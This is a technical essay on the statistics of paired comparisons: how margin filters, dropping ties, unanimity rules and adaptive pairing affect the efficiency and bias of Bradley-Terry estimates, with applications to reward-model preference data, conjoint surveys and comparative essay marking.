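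A path has a drawback that the determinant doesn't measure. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, warn that a design with as few points as unknowns provides no way to check the model. On a path, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce any set of win rates between 0 and 100%, so the data can't be used to test whether the gaps add up. At a spacing of 1.5 logits, moving a tenth of the comparisons to the two pairs that are two steps apart makes this test possible and lowers the D-efficiency only to 96%.

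### What a margin filter costs

Keep the spacing at 1.5 logits, so that the items have values of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. Suppose that a margin filter with perfect knowledge of the true gaps discards every pair below 2 logits. It removes all three pairs of neighbours, which are the only pairs in the best design. Two pairs with a gap of 3 logits and one with a gap of 4.5 remain. They still connect the four items, and the best way to use them is to give each a third of the budget. The D-efficiency is then

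( 6.7³ / (22.1² × 92) )^(1/3) ≈ 0.19

so the filtered design needs about 5.3 times as many comparisons. With 300 judgments, the standard errors in logits are as follows:

| Design | D-efficiency | First to second item | Second to third item | First to fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| All six pairs equally | 70% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gaps of 2 logits or more | 19% | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

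An analyst who knew nothing about the items and divided the budget equally would do far better than one who used the filter. After filtering, the standard errors for the gaps between neighbouring items are almost as large as the gaps themselves. The filter doesn't help with the gap between the two end items either. Using all 300 judgments on that pair would give a standard error of 0.55, compared with 0.45 from adding up the three gaps between neighbours.

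If anything, these figures overstate how well the filter performs, because they rely on a large-sample approximation. In 100 comparisons between the items at the two ends of the scale, the worse item should win about once. In roughly a third of such data sets it never wins, which makes the estimated gap infinite.

### Measuring a small gap through a third item

The loss is even larger for a small gap. In the sky example, answers A, B and D have values of 3, 2.8 and 0. A direct comparison of A with its padded copy B has a unit variance of 4.04, so measuring their gap with a standard error of 0.1 logits would take about 400 judgments.

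If a filter removes that pair, the analyst has to compare each answer with D and subtract the results. The unit variances of these two comparisons are 22.1 and 18.5, and each comparison gets half the budget, so the variance for a budget of one judgment is 2 × (22.1 + 18.5), or about 81. This is 20 times the variance of comparing the pair directly. The same precision would take about 8,100 judgments.

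The D-criterion partly hides this loss. The D-optimal design for the three answers puts 49% of the judgments on A and B, 47% on B and D, and 3% on A and D. Leaving out the first pair and splitting the judgments equally between the other two lowers the D-efficiency to 43%, so matching the optimal design takes 2.3 times as many judgments. This overall figure looks tolerable because the two wide gaps keep the same precision and the whole loss falls on the small gap. The c-criterion suits someone who mainly wants to know whether A is better than B, because it puts all the judgments on that pair.

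### Designing without knowing the values

Choosing the best pairs for the designs above requires knowing the values that the judgments are meant to help estimate, so the designer must guess them. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal, meaning that they are the best if the guess is right. If the designer confuses the two middle items in the row with 1.5-logit spacing and builds the path in the wrong order, the D-efficiency drops to 45%, compared with 70% for an equal split.

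Atkinson and Woods give a more extreme case, a logistic curve whose midpoint and slope are both unknown. The efficiency is 5.7% if the true slope is four times as steep as the designer assumed, because nearly every outcome is certain in advance, and 42% if it is a quarter as steep. This fits the advice of Toner and colleagues to assume weights somewhat larger than expected.

The simplest solution is to treat all items as equal when choosing the pairs. Nyarko does this, and so does *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018). It works well if the gaps between items really are small. If they are large, the number of extra judgments needed depends on the number of items. With four widely spaced items, an equal split uses half the judgments on neighbours and needs at most about twice as many judgments as the best path. With 20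 such items, only 19 of the 190 pairs are neighbours, so an equal split could need up to ten times as many.

Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to get rough values for the main design. A designer who already has some idea of the values can instead describe them with a probability distribution and choose the design that does best on average. Huan and colleagues also describe minimax designs, which guard against the least favourable values. Atkinson and Woods object that these values often lie at the edge of the range considered and may be very unlikely, so protecting against them can hurt performance everywhere else.

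If judgments arrive in batches, the analyst can re-estimate the values after each batch and use them to choose the next pairs. This seems the most natural approach for a large set of items, because the first batch only needs to put them in a rough order. Osting and colleagues can choose pairs without first estimating the values, but only because their data record the size of each difference, such as the margin of victory in a game. Such data have no p(1 − p) factor, so the best schedule doesn't depend on how good the teams are.

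### When items share features

So far, a comparison has given information only about items that the graph links to the two compared. If an item's value is a weighted sum of k features, every comparison helps estimate the same few weights. The graph then doesn't have to be connected, but the feature differences between paired items must include k linearly independent vectors. This takes at least k pairs, and according to Huan and colleagues, an optimal design never needs more than k(k + 1)/2. Two or three well-chosen pairs can therefore be enough for two features, even with thousands of items.

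Shared features can also reverse the result for A, B and D. When each answer had its own value, measuring the gap between A and B through D took 20 times as many judgments as comparing A with B directly. Suppose instead that the three answers differ only in accuracy, and that value is twice the accuracy. The gap between A and B is then a fixed fraction of the gap between A and D, so anything that helps to estimate the weight on accuracy helps to estimate both gaps. By the formula for a single weight, u²p(1 − p), comparing A with D gives 41 times as much information as comparing A with B, so it is a much better way to measure the gap between A and B.

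Reward models fall between these two cases. A and B differ in padding, and comparing A with D may reveal little about padding. Wide pairs can replace close ones only if the wide pairs vary the same features in enough different combinations.

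## When discarding close pairs biases the estimates

The filtered designs in the last section needed far more judgments, but with enough of them the estimates would still have converged to the right values. Filters in real training recipes often lack this guarantee. It depends on whether the rule for keeping a pair uses only the two items or also the judge's answer.

### Selection on the pair

Suppose a developer predicts every gap with a model trained on other data, discards the pairs with a predicted gap below 2 logits, and only then pays judges to compare the rest. This is selection on the pair. The filter doesn't change how the judges answer the remaining questions, so every remaining pair keeps the win rate that the Bradley-Terry model gives it.

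Maximum likelihood therefore still works. At the true gap, the slope of the log-likelihood is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, so it averages p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. Since this is true of each pair by itself, removing some pairs doesn't shift the estimates in large samples. The predictions needn't be any good, because bad ones only waste judgments. The developer can even apply the filter after collecting the labels, as long as the labels play no part in it. (A developer who keeps updating the predictions with new answers faces a different problem, which the next section covers.)

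In the sky example, such a filter removes the pair A and B. Judges still prefer A to D 95.3% of the time and B to D 94.3% of the time. These rates correspond to 3 and 2.8 logits, and subtracting them gives the correct gap of 0.2. The only drawback is the twentyfold increase in judgments.

This argument requires the remaining pairs to identify every value or feature weight, though there needn't be many of them. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) proves that maximum likelihood can recover the values even if judges compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

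The argument also assumes that the model is correct. Suppose judges lose concentration on one judgment in ten and pick at random. A then beats D 90.7% of the time and B beats D 89.8% of the time, which correspond to 2.28 and 2.18 logits. The estimated gap between A and B is 0.10, half the true gap, and collecting more judgments doesn't correct it. A direct comparison would have given 0.18, because random answers barely change a win rate close to 50%. When the model is wrong, the fitted values depend on which pairs are in the data, so even selection on the pair can cause bias.

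### Selection on the answer

In many published recipes, however, the judge model's scores determine both the winner and which pairs are kept. Filters on human grades also use one judgment for both purposes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect preference data, quotes the rule used for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. The developers included a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed a preference stronger than the weakest grade, left out ties, and gave all remaining comparisons equal weight. Meta's rule for Llama 3 is similar.

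To see what this does, suppose that a judgment stays in the data with probability a if the first item wins and b if the second item wins. The filter multiplies the odds on the first item by a/b, so the gap that fits the remaining judgments is

fitted gap = d + log(a/b)

If a and b are equal, as they are under selection on the pair, the gap is unchanged. If they differ, the estimate is biased, and collecting more judgments makes it more precise without removing the bias. The size of the bias depends on how judges decide when to report a preference.

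### Judges who report only clear differences

Rao and Kupper proposed a simple account of ties in 1967. The judge feels a difference equal to the true gap plus random noise, and reports a preference only if the felt difference exceeds a threshold t in one direction or the other. Otherwise the judge declares a tie. With logistic noise, the first item wins with probability σ(d − t) and the second with probability σ(−d − t). If the developer drops the ties, the remaining judgments fit

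fitted gap = log( σ(d − t) / σ(−d − t) ) = log( (1 + e^(d+t)) / (1 + e^(t−d)) )

Near d = 0, this curve has a slope of 2σ(t), which is 1 when the threshold is zero and approaches 2 as the threshold rises, so the filter can at most double a small gap. When d is large, the numerator is about e^(d+t) and the denominator about 1, so a large gap grows by about t. With a threshold of one logit, judges call equal items a tie 46% of the time, and true gaps of 0.2 and 3 become about 0.29 and 3.89.

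The gaps grow because upsets usually come from weak impressions. When judges compare A with D, a threshold of one logit removes 8% of A's wins but 62% of D's. The fractions kept are therefore a = 0.92 and b = 0.38, and the logarithm of their ratio is the 0.89 added to the gap.

A filter on the rated gap works the same way, with t as the cut-off. It doesn't stretch every gap by quite the same factor, so the fitted gaps no longer add up. At t = 1, the gap from A to B becomes 0.29 and the gap from B to D becomes 3.67. These sum to 3.96, but comparing A with D directly gives 3.89, so a model fitted to all three pairs can't match all three gaps exactly.

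Ties cause the opposite error if judges have to pick a winner and settle close calls at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that this shrinks the fitted gaps. With a threshold t of one logit, a true gap of 0.2 logits is fitted as 0.16 and a gap of 3 as 2.61. The shrinkage never exceeds log((e^t + e^(−t))/2), which is 0.43 logits here. But if judges follow their slight preference in close calls, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and there is no bias.

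The bias is small when ties are rare. In the Vienna university survey, about 11% of the answers were "no preference". Cattelan first counted each tie as half a win for each university, which has the same effect on average as a coin toss. When she refitted the data with a threshold for ties, London's estimated value rose only from 0.982 to 0.998.

### When dropping ties changes nothing

Davidson's model of 1970 also allows ties but leads to a different conclusion. If two items have strengths s₁ and s₂ (each e to the power of its value), the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

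first wins : second wins : tie = s₁ : s₂ : δ√(s₁s₂)

where δ sets how common ties are. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out, the chance of winning, given that there is no tie, is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. A tie takes the same share from both items' wins, so a = b and dropping the ties costs only precision. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) calls this a gated model. The gap determines how likely the judge is to express a preference, but whether the judge does so says nothing about which item wins.

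The estimated gap therefore depends on the model, even for the same data. On the Vienna counts for London and Paris (186 to 91, with 26 ties), Davidson's model gives a gap of log(186/91), or 0.71 logits, the same as dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's model gives a gap of 0.65 logits, with a threshold of 0.19, so under that model dropping the ties exaggerates the gap by 9%. Both models reproduce all three counts, so a single pair can't show which is right.

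The frequency of ties between unequal items can help tell the models apart. If equal items tie 46% of the time under both models, the Rao-Kupper model predicts 10% ties at a gap of 3 logits and the Davidson model predicts 27%. At 5 logits, the figures are 1.6% and 12%. A developer who has recorded ties can check which pattern fits.

Real ties may follow neither pattern. St. Gallen and Barcelona had almost the same value to the Vienna students, and 8% had no preference between them. Milan and Barcelona were slightly further apart in value, yet 22% had no preference. Perhaps Milan and Barcelona seemed more alike. If so, judges declare ties more readily on near-duplicate pairs than on balanced pairs, and dropping ties loses less evidence about trade-offs than filtering by the gap in value would.

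Davidson's model can also fit badly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that it did clearly worse than three simple rules: ignoring ties, splitting them, and counting each tie as a win for both sides. However, many of the ties in that study came from a rule that counted small differences in performance as ties, which is much closer to a threshold than to Davidson's assumption.

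### Keeping only unanimous judgments

Some developers ask several judges about each pair and keep it only if they all agree. With k independent judges, all of them choose the first item with probability p^k and the second with probability (1 − p)^k. The logit of the surviving labels is

log( p^k / (1 − p)^k ) = k × d

so the filter multiplies every gap by k. With three judges, a preference of 60 to 40 becomes 77 to 23 among the pairs that survive. This also applies if the judges are certain of their own answers but have different tastes, in which case the filter understates the size of the minority.

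When three judges split two to one, the majority label has odds of 3p²(1 − p) to 3p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p to 1 − p. The majority labels on split pairs therefore reflect the true gap, but the filter discards them.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, used this filter with language models as judges and checked the results with four human annotators. The annotators reached a consensus on 62% of 50 unanimous pairs and 38% of 50 split pairs. Where they did, the models' label matched theirs 77% of the time on the unanimous pairs and 58% on the split ones. The filter did select clearer pairs, but a match rate of only 77% suggests that the language models shared some errors or judged by different criteria from the annotators. Because judges who make the same mistakes are not independent, they agree more often than the formula predicts,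 and the surviving labels contain less information than the number of judges suggests.

### Why a stretched scale is not a coarser one

The formulas for ties and unanimity don't support the conclusion that a model trained without close pairs will estimate only large differences. The table shows the fitted gap after each treatment, and its last column gives the ratio of the widest gap to the narrowest.

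| Treatment | True gap 0.2 | True gap 1 | True gap 3 | Widest ÷ narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the pair | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Davidson, ties dropped | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 15 |
| Threshold of 1, ties dropped | 0.29 | 1.43 | 3.89 | 13.3 |
| Threshold of 3, ties dropped | 0.38 | 1.89 | 5.31 | 13.9 |
| Threshold of 1, ties settled by coin toss | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.61 | 16.6 |
| Three judges, unanimous only | 0.60 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 15 |

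None of the treatments changes the order of the items. With a threshold, dropping ties enlarges small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Only the coin toss shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, because it keeps close calls. If filtering leaves a model with coarse distinctions, the cause must be something else, such as features that vary only within the discarded pairs.

A stretched scale still affects training. With three judges, a unanimity filter turns a gap of one logit into a gap of three. In DPO with β at 0.1, this raises the required change in relative likelihood from a factor of 22,000 to about ten trillion. The developer can undo this by tripling β, and someone who tunes β by experiment may do so without knowing the reason.

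Such a correction fails if different parts of the data go through different filters. Suppose a developer keeps only unanimous judgments on accuracy but all judgments on style, and trains one reward model on both. The estimated accuracy gaps will be three times too large relative to the style gaps, so the model will give accuracy too much weight. It will still correctly rank answers that differ only in accuracy or only in style, but it may misrank answers that differ in both. The LLM-jp-4 recipe, which used different scales and cut-offs for helpfulness and safety, may have had a mild form of this problem.

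Accuracy tests are a poor way to detect stretching, since they only check which response scores higher. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted pairs of forum answers into four groups by their difference in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained a preference model on each group. All four models had between 62.3% and 63.1% accuracy on one set of human preferences, and the other benchmarks showed no consistent advantage for large vote differences. The models' score gaps could still have been on quite different scales.

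### Filters that confirm their own predictions

A more drastic kind of selection on the answer removes every label that contradicts a model's prediction. Suppose judges prefer the first item in a pair 60 times in 100. A model trained on these labels correctly estimates a gap of 0.41 logits, so it predicts a win for the first item. If the developer then uses this model to clean the data, the 40 labels for the second item are removed. The first item now has 60 wins in 60 comparisons. In the formula, a = 1 and b = 0, and the fitted gap is infinite. In practice, the estimate from a second model trained on the cleaned data depends on how long training runs and on any penalty against large scores.

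This does more harm than a uniform stretch, because a 60-40 preference and a 95-5 preference both turn into certainties, and the data no longer show which matters more. Since small differences now look as decisive as large ones, this still isn't a shift towards coarse distinctions.

The filter can also make a wrong ranking look certain. With only ten judgments on the 60-40 pair, there is a 17% chance that most of them favour the worse item, and the filter would then delete every vote for the better one. Preference data sets often have just one label per pair, but the same problem arises with features that many pairs share. If people slightly prefer answers with examples and the first model estimates the opposite, the filter removes the evidence that could have corrected it.

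Training the first model on separate data removes the circularity, but whether a pair is kept still depends on its label. Even a model that estimated every gap correctly would contradict 45% of the labels at a gap of 0.2 logits and 27% at one logit. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in public DPO data sets with a reward model's scores and found a non-negligible share of contradictions in most task categories. The paper presents this as support for filtering by reward. Some of these labels are probably mistakes, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts some contradictions for close pairs.

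However, strong practical evidence supports such filters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They trained one reward model on labels that people had carefully verified, sometimes with search engines and other tools. They then kept an unverified pair if its label agreed with this model and with either a group of language-model judges or their best current reward model. In an early test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding filtered pairs brought steady gains. They also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added these to the training data, which raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

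These gains are easier to understand if many of the public labels were wrong. If the labels had only reflected random disagreement over close pairs, the noise would have averaged out as the data grew, and 12 million extra labels should have helped. Reversing a label is also much like replacing it with the verified model's prediction, so the final model learns from the careful human judgments indirectly, through millions of new examples. This works when the filtering model is more accurate than the labels. The benchmarks mostly test whether the model picks the right response, so they don't show whether it still predicts a 60-40 split when people's preferences are split 60-40.

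### Training on ties and grades

Instead of filtering, a developer can keep the ties and grades and model how judges produce them, which means estimating the threshold t as well. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves that the usual large-sample standard errors are valid for both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, though it treats the threshold as known. If the ties are already gone, a developer can still fit the curve σ(d − t) ÷ (σ(d − t) + σ(−d − t)) in place of σ(d), but the value of t must come from elsewhere, such as a record of how many ties there were.

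Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO. With Rao and Kupper's model, the loss for a clear preference is −log σ(gap − t), where the gap is the difference between the two DPO scores. For a tie it is

−log σ(gap − t) − log σ(−gap − t) + a constant

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. They set t to log 3, or 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time.

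In one experiment, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the trained model's translations worse. Adding the tied pairs with either model of ties kept the translations about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point.

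The effect on the scores was larger. On new tied pairs, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave score gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2 logits at β = 0.1, compared with 1.3 for Rao and Kupper's model. DPO was therefore predicting a near-certain winner between translations of almost equal quality. The metric always labelled the higher-scoring translation as the winner, so the clear pairs contained no upsets and nothing in the data limited the size of the gaps. For this reason, the result doesn't contradict the argument that selection on the pair is harmless.

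It isn't obvious who should decide what counts as a tie. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu and colleagues used two language models to judge whether the responses in about 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The models evidently had different thresholds, so data from several judges may need a separate threshold t for each judge.

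Grades such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better" extend the same idea by giving the judge several thresholds instead of one. Developers have usually handled grades with rules of thumb, such as the margin term in Llama 2's loss. Some assign each grade a probability instead. If the strongest grade is assigned 95% and the weakest 65%, the target gaps are 2.9 and 0.6 logits, so the developer has chosen the scale in advance.

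In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the thresholds along with the reward model. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two public data sets with seven grades, from −3 to +3, and tested each on two benchmarks. Their main method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Older rules scored highest in most of the others, sometimes by several points, so the method improved accuracy, but unevenly.

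The better argument for the method is that it predicts how strong a preference is. On 448 new pairs, it came within one grade of the human answer 72.5% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models with the older rules and added thresholds afterwards, but none reached 50%. When they shifted the training grades by one level, accuracy hardly changed, because the estimated thresholds moved to compensate.

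They also report that the average score gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.8 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to 0.5 with their method. This comparison is harder to interpret because their method penalizes large thresholds, which tends to shrink all the scores. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a smaller scale rather than milder mistakes.

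## When seeking out close pairs distorts the scale

A margin filter discards close pairs. Some programs instead seek them out, using the answers so far to estimate which items are close in value and asking judges to compare those next. Comparing near-equals gives the most information about an item's position on a scale, but because the program chooses pairs using estimates, errors in those estimates affect which pairs come next.

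### How early errors pick the later questions

Suppose many pairs all have a true gap of 1 logit. In the first round of judgments, half the pairs appear to have a gap of 0.4 and half a gap of 1.6. The program then orders a second round, with the same number of judgments per pair, only for the pairs that look close. The new judgments give an average gap of 1, so the combined estimate for those pairs rises to 0.7. The other pairs are not judged again, so their estimates stay at 1.6. The average estimate across all pairs is now (0.7 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 1.15, or 15% too large, even though the judgments in each round were right on average.

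New judgments correct the gaps that were underestimated but not the ones that were overestimated. Every judgment stays in the data, so this differs from the selection on the answer described in the last section. It also differs from pure selection on the pair, because the judgments used to choose the pairs also enter the estimates.

### Graded comparisons in marketing research

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, the commercial survey method that Hauser and Toubia found inefficient, also has this problem. Respondents first state how important each product feature is to them. They then rate how much they prefer one product of a balanced pair to the other. The program uses the importance statements and the ratings given so far to choose each pair.

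Their simplest example has two features, worth 30 and 20 points. The first question asks how much more a product with only feature 1 is worth than one with only feature 2. The correct answer is 10 points, but the respondent's answer includes a random error. The program then asks for the value of whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that is the most balanced question left. It uses the first answer to work out the value of the other feature.

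If the first answer is positive, the program asks about feature 2 and adds the first answer to get feature 1. Positive first answers are too high on average, so feature 1 comes out too high. If the first answer is negative, the program asks about feature 1 and subtracts the first answer, which is too low on average, so feature 2 comes out too high. Neither case produces an offsetting underestimate. If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, the average estimates are about 37 and 27. Both are about 7 points too high, which is 23% of the larger weight and 35% of the smaller.

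Hauser and Toubia then simulated 1,000 respondents with identical tastes, who each answered 20 questions about a laptop bag. The ten true weights ran from 10 to 100. The estimate of the smallest weight was 18.1% too high, while the estimate of the largest was 11.6% too high. This uneven inflation distorts trade-offs. Price had a true weight of only 20 and was among the most inflated, so the estimated willingness to pay for the most valuable feature was $142 instead of $150.

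To confirm the cause, they kept the questions the program had chosen but drew new random errors for the answers, and the bias vanished. Their evidence from real people is weaker. Weights were 42% larger on average among 80 people who answered adaptive questions than among 88 who answered a fixed set. But the two groups may have had different tastes, and the small weights were not significantly more inflated than the large ones.

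The bias can change direction. When the simulated respondents differed in taste and one regression covered all of them, the average weight came out 41% too low. The program tends to choose direct questions about a feature when the respondent cares little for it, so the pooled data contain too many low valuations. Drawing new errors did not help here, because the choice of questions also depended on the respondents' tastes.

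These answers were grades, not plain choices. Hauser and Toubia also tested an adaptive method that asks for plain choices and found no such inflation of small weights. Their numbers for graded answers therefore don't carry over directly to the paired judgments used for language models.

### Whether the bias matters once the data are in

Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that an analyst who already has the data can ignore how the program chose the questions. They repeated the argument in a 2008 conference volume from Sawtooth Software, the company that sells the program. The probability of a whole survey is the product of the probabilities of each answer, given its question and the weights, and of each question, given the earlier answers. The program picks its questions from the earlier answers alone, so the question probabilities equal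 1 whatever the weights are, and the likelihood is the same as if a researcher had fixed all the questions in advance.

Their own simulation shows the bias. People with true weights of 1 and 2 answered three questions, and the first two answers determined the third question. Fitting each person separately and averaging the estimates gave 1.198 and 2.406, about a fifth too high, even though the fits used every answer.

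The pairs with a gap of 1 logit show how both claims can hold. Averaging the separate estimates gives 1.15. But if the analyst knows all the pairs have the same gap and pools the judgments, each batch counts equally and the result is (0.4 + 1 + 1.6) ÷ 3 = 1. Likewise, one regression on all the answers in Liu, Otter and Allenby's simulation would have converged on 1 and 2, because everyone in it had the same weights. So Hauser and Toubia are right about the average error of many small, separate fits, which matters to a company that surveys a thousand customers and averages their weights. Liu, Otter and Allenby are right that the likelihood needs no correction, but the values that maximize it can still be biased when each rests on a handful of answers.

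Their argument also requires the fit to include every answer that helped to choose a question. According to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004), the laptop-bag simulation used respondents' opening statements about importance to choose questions but left them out of the fit. This omission can't fully explain the bias, since the three-question simulation included every answer and was still biased.

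Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument to plain choices and measured the bias from discarding data. They simulated 10,000 people choosing among monthly travel plans in 16 rounds. The first two rounds offered random plans, and then a recommender offered the plans it predicted each person would like best. Its offers depended on earlier answers, as they do when a method seeks out close pairs. The true average value of access to public transport was $100 a month, and the first three rounds together gave an estimate of $96. The third round alone gave $191, because people who had already favored public transport saw more plans that included it. Rounds 3 to 8 together gave $104, because the bias shrank as answers from the later rounds came to determine most of the offers.

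### Adaptive marking of school essays

Examination researchers ask teachers and examiners for plain paired judgments of essays and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. This takes many comparisons when the pairs are mostly random. *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which a reliability of 0.70 took at least 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 37. Alastair Pollitt, who developed an adaptive version, claimed a reliability of 0.94 or more after about 13 comparisons per piece.

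Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) describe the pairing rule in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*. The first pairs are random. For the next few rounds, the program matches essays that have won equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Once it has enough results to estimate each essay's value, it pairs essays whose estimates are within a set distance of each other. In their trial, 23 judges compared 564 geography essays. The program began using estimated values in the fourth round, and the reported reliability after twelve and a half rounds was 0.97.

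Reliability here has a specific meaning:

reliability = (variance of the estimated values − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the estimated values

Reliability is supposed to be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between essays. If the pairing rule stretches the scale, the variance rises and so does the reported reliability.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report simulations in which adaptive pairing gave reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. If judges tossed a coin every time, the true spread would be zero, but by the formula, a reliability of 0.8 with 13 comparisons per essay requires estimates with a standard deviation of at least 1.2 logits. Pairing the same essays at random would give a spread about as large as the standard errors predict, and a reliability near zero.

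Judgments made by coin toss can still produce a scale. Suppose luck in the early rounds puts one group of essays 1.5 logits above another, and the program then mostly compares essays within each group. Each essay wins about half of these comparisons, as the model predicts for essays of similar estimated value, so the gap between the groups remains. If the program compared essays from different groups, the model would predict that the higher one wins 82% of the time, but it would win only about half the time, and the gap would soon shrink. Verhavert and colleagues likewise write that adaptive pairing reduces the chance of collecting contradictory information.

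The usual standard error hides the problem, because its formula treats the values of an essay's opponents as known. Each comparison within a group shrinks the standard errors, even though it doesn't help measure the distance between the groups.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real judgments of English essays. One study used adaptive pairs and another used non-adaptive ones. Judges also compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which showed how far the adaptive scale had stretched. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the all-pairs comparisons gave an estimate of 0.82. The non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70.

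Some of the remaining advantage may be real, and the formulas give a rough estimate of how much. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) reports that essays in these studies received an average of 14.4 judgments with adaptive pairs and 13.4 with random ones. With 13.4 random comparisons, a reliability of 0.70 implies that the essays' true values have a standard deviation of about 1 logit. If all 14.4 adaptive comparisons had paired essays of exactly equal true value, reliability would have risen to about 0.78. Even then, a true reliability of 0.97 would need a standard deviation of 3 logits.

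Benton and Gallacher also checked both scales against the candidates' marks in English language coursework and English literature. The scale from random pairs predicted both sets of marks better. This makes it very unlikely that the adaptive scale was as precise as 0.97 suggests. It doesn't prove that random pairing is better, because the difference was modest and comes from one set of 150 essays.

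Stretching the scale doesn't by itself reorder the essays, so an examiner who needs only a rank order may not mind. The size of the gaps matters if the values become marks, and it also matters for reward models.

In essay marking, the scale can be distorted even when the analysis keeps all the judgments and uses the correct likelihood. Each essay has its own value, estimated from a dozen or so judgments, and adding more essays adds more values to estimate. The errors therefore do not average out as they did when a thousand respondents shared the same two weights. A Bayesian fit can reduce the problem by treating the essays' values as draws from a common distribution and estimating its spread from all the data. It then pulls extreme estimates towards the middle when little evidence supports them.

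### Ways to limit the distortion

The simplest precaution is to include some random pairs throughout the study. These pairs connect items that the program would otherwise keep apart, so an item that wins its early comparisons by luck can't stay overrated for long. Random pairs are only somewhat less informative if the items are fairly close together. If item positions have a standard deviation of 1 logit, a random pair gives on average about 73% as much information on an item's position as a pair of equally matched items.

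Verhavert and colleagues propose comparing new essays only with a reference set whose values come from an earlier study with non-adaptive pairs. The program still picks close opponents, but their values stay fixed, so the values of the new essays can't drift apart as a group. Computerized school tests avoid the inflation in the same way, by fixing each question's difficulty before candidates sit the test. The method requires a reliable reference set and new essays from a similar task.

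All the judgments that influenced the choice of pairs should normally stay in the fit, as Danaf and colleagues' simulation shows. The one useful exception is to choose the pairs using a first batch and then estimate the values only from fresh judgments on those pairs. If each item has a single value that all judges share, this is ordinary selection on the pair, and the early errors can't affect the result. However, this approach wastes the first batch, and it fails if the same people with differing tastes answer both batches and the analyst pools them, as in the simulation whose result came out 41% too low.

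None of these measures shows whether the finished scale is right. To check this, the analyst needs a separate test set of random pairs whose judgments are not used to choose pairs or fit values. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2 logits for some of these pairs, so the better item should win 88% of the time. If it wins only 73% of the time, the real gap is 1 logit and the scale is twice as wide as it should be. Ordinary estimation error also makes predicted gaps somewhat too wide, so a scale built from the same number of random pairs is a useful benchmark. The test pairs must be random because a stretched scale and a correct one both predict results near 50/50 on pairs that the program picked for being close.

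## How a filter loses fine distinctions

Neither a need for more judgments nor a stretched scale by itself leaves a model with only coarse distinctions. The most plausible argument that discarding close pairs does so has four premises:

1. Some traits decide a comparison only when the two answers are otherwise about equally good.
2. A margin filter removes the pairs that isolate these traits.
3. The remaining pairs reveal little about them.
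4. Training pulls weights with little support in the data towards zero.

If all four hold, the trained model gives fine traits too little weight.

### One coarse trait and one fine one

Suppose an answer's value is 4 logits if it is correct, plus 1 if it has some fine trait, such as a well-chosen example. A filter drops every pair of answers whose true values differ by less than 2 logits.

| The two answers differ in | Gap (logits) | Better answer wins | After the filter |
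|---|---|---|---|
| Fine trait only | 1 | 73.1% | Dropped |
| Correctness only | 4 | 98.2% | Kept |
| Both, on opposite sides | 3 | 95.3% | Kept |
| Both, on the same side | 5 | 99.3% | Kept |

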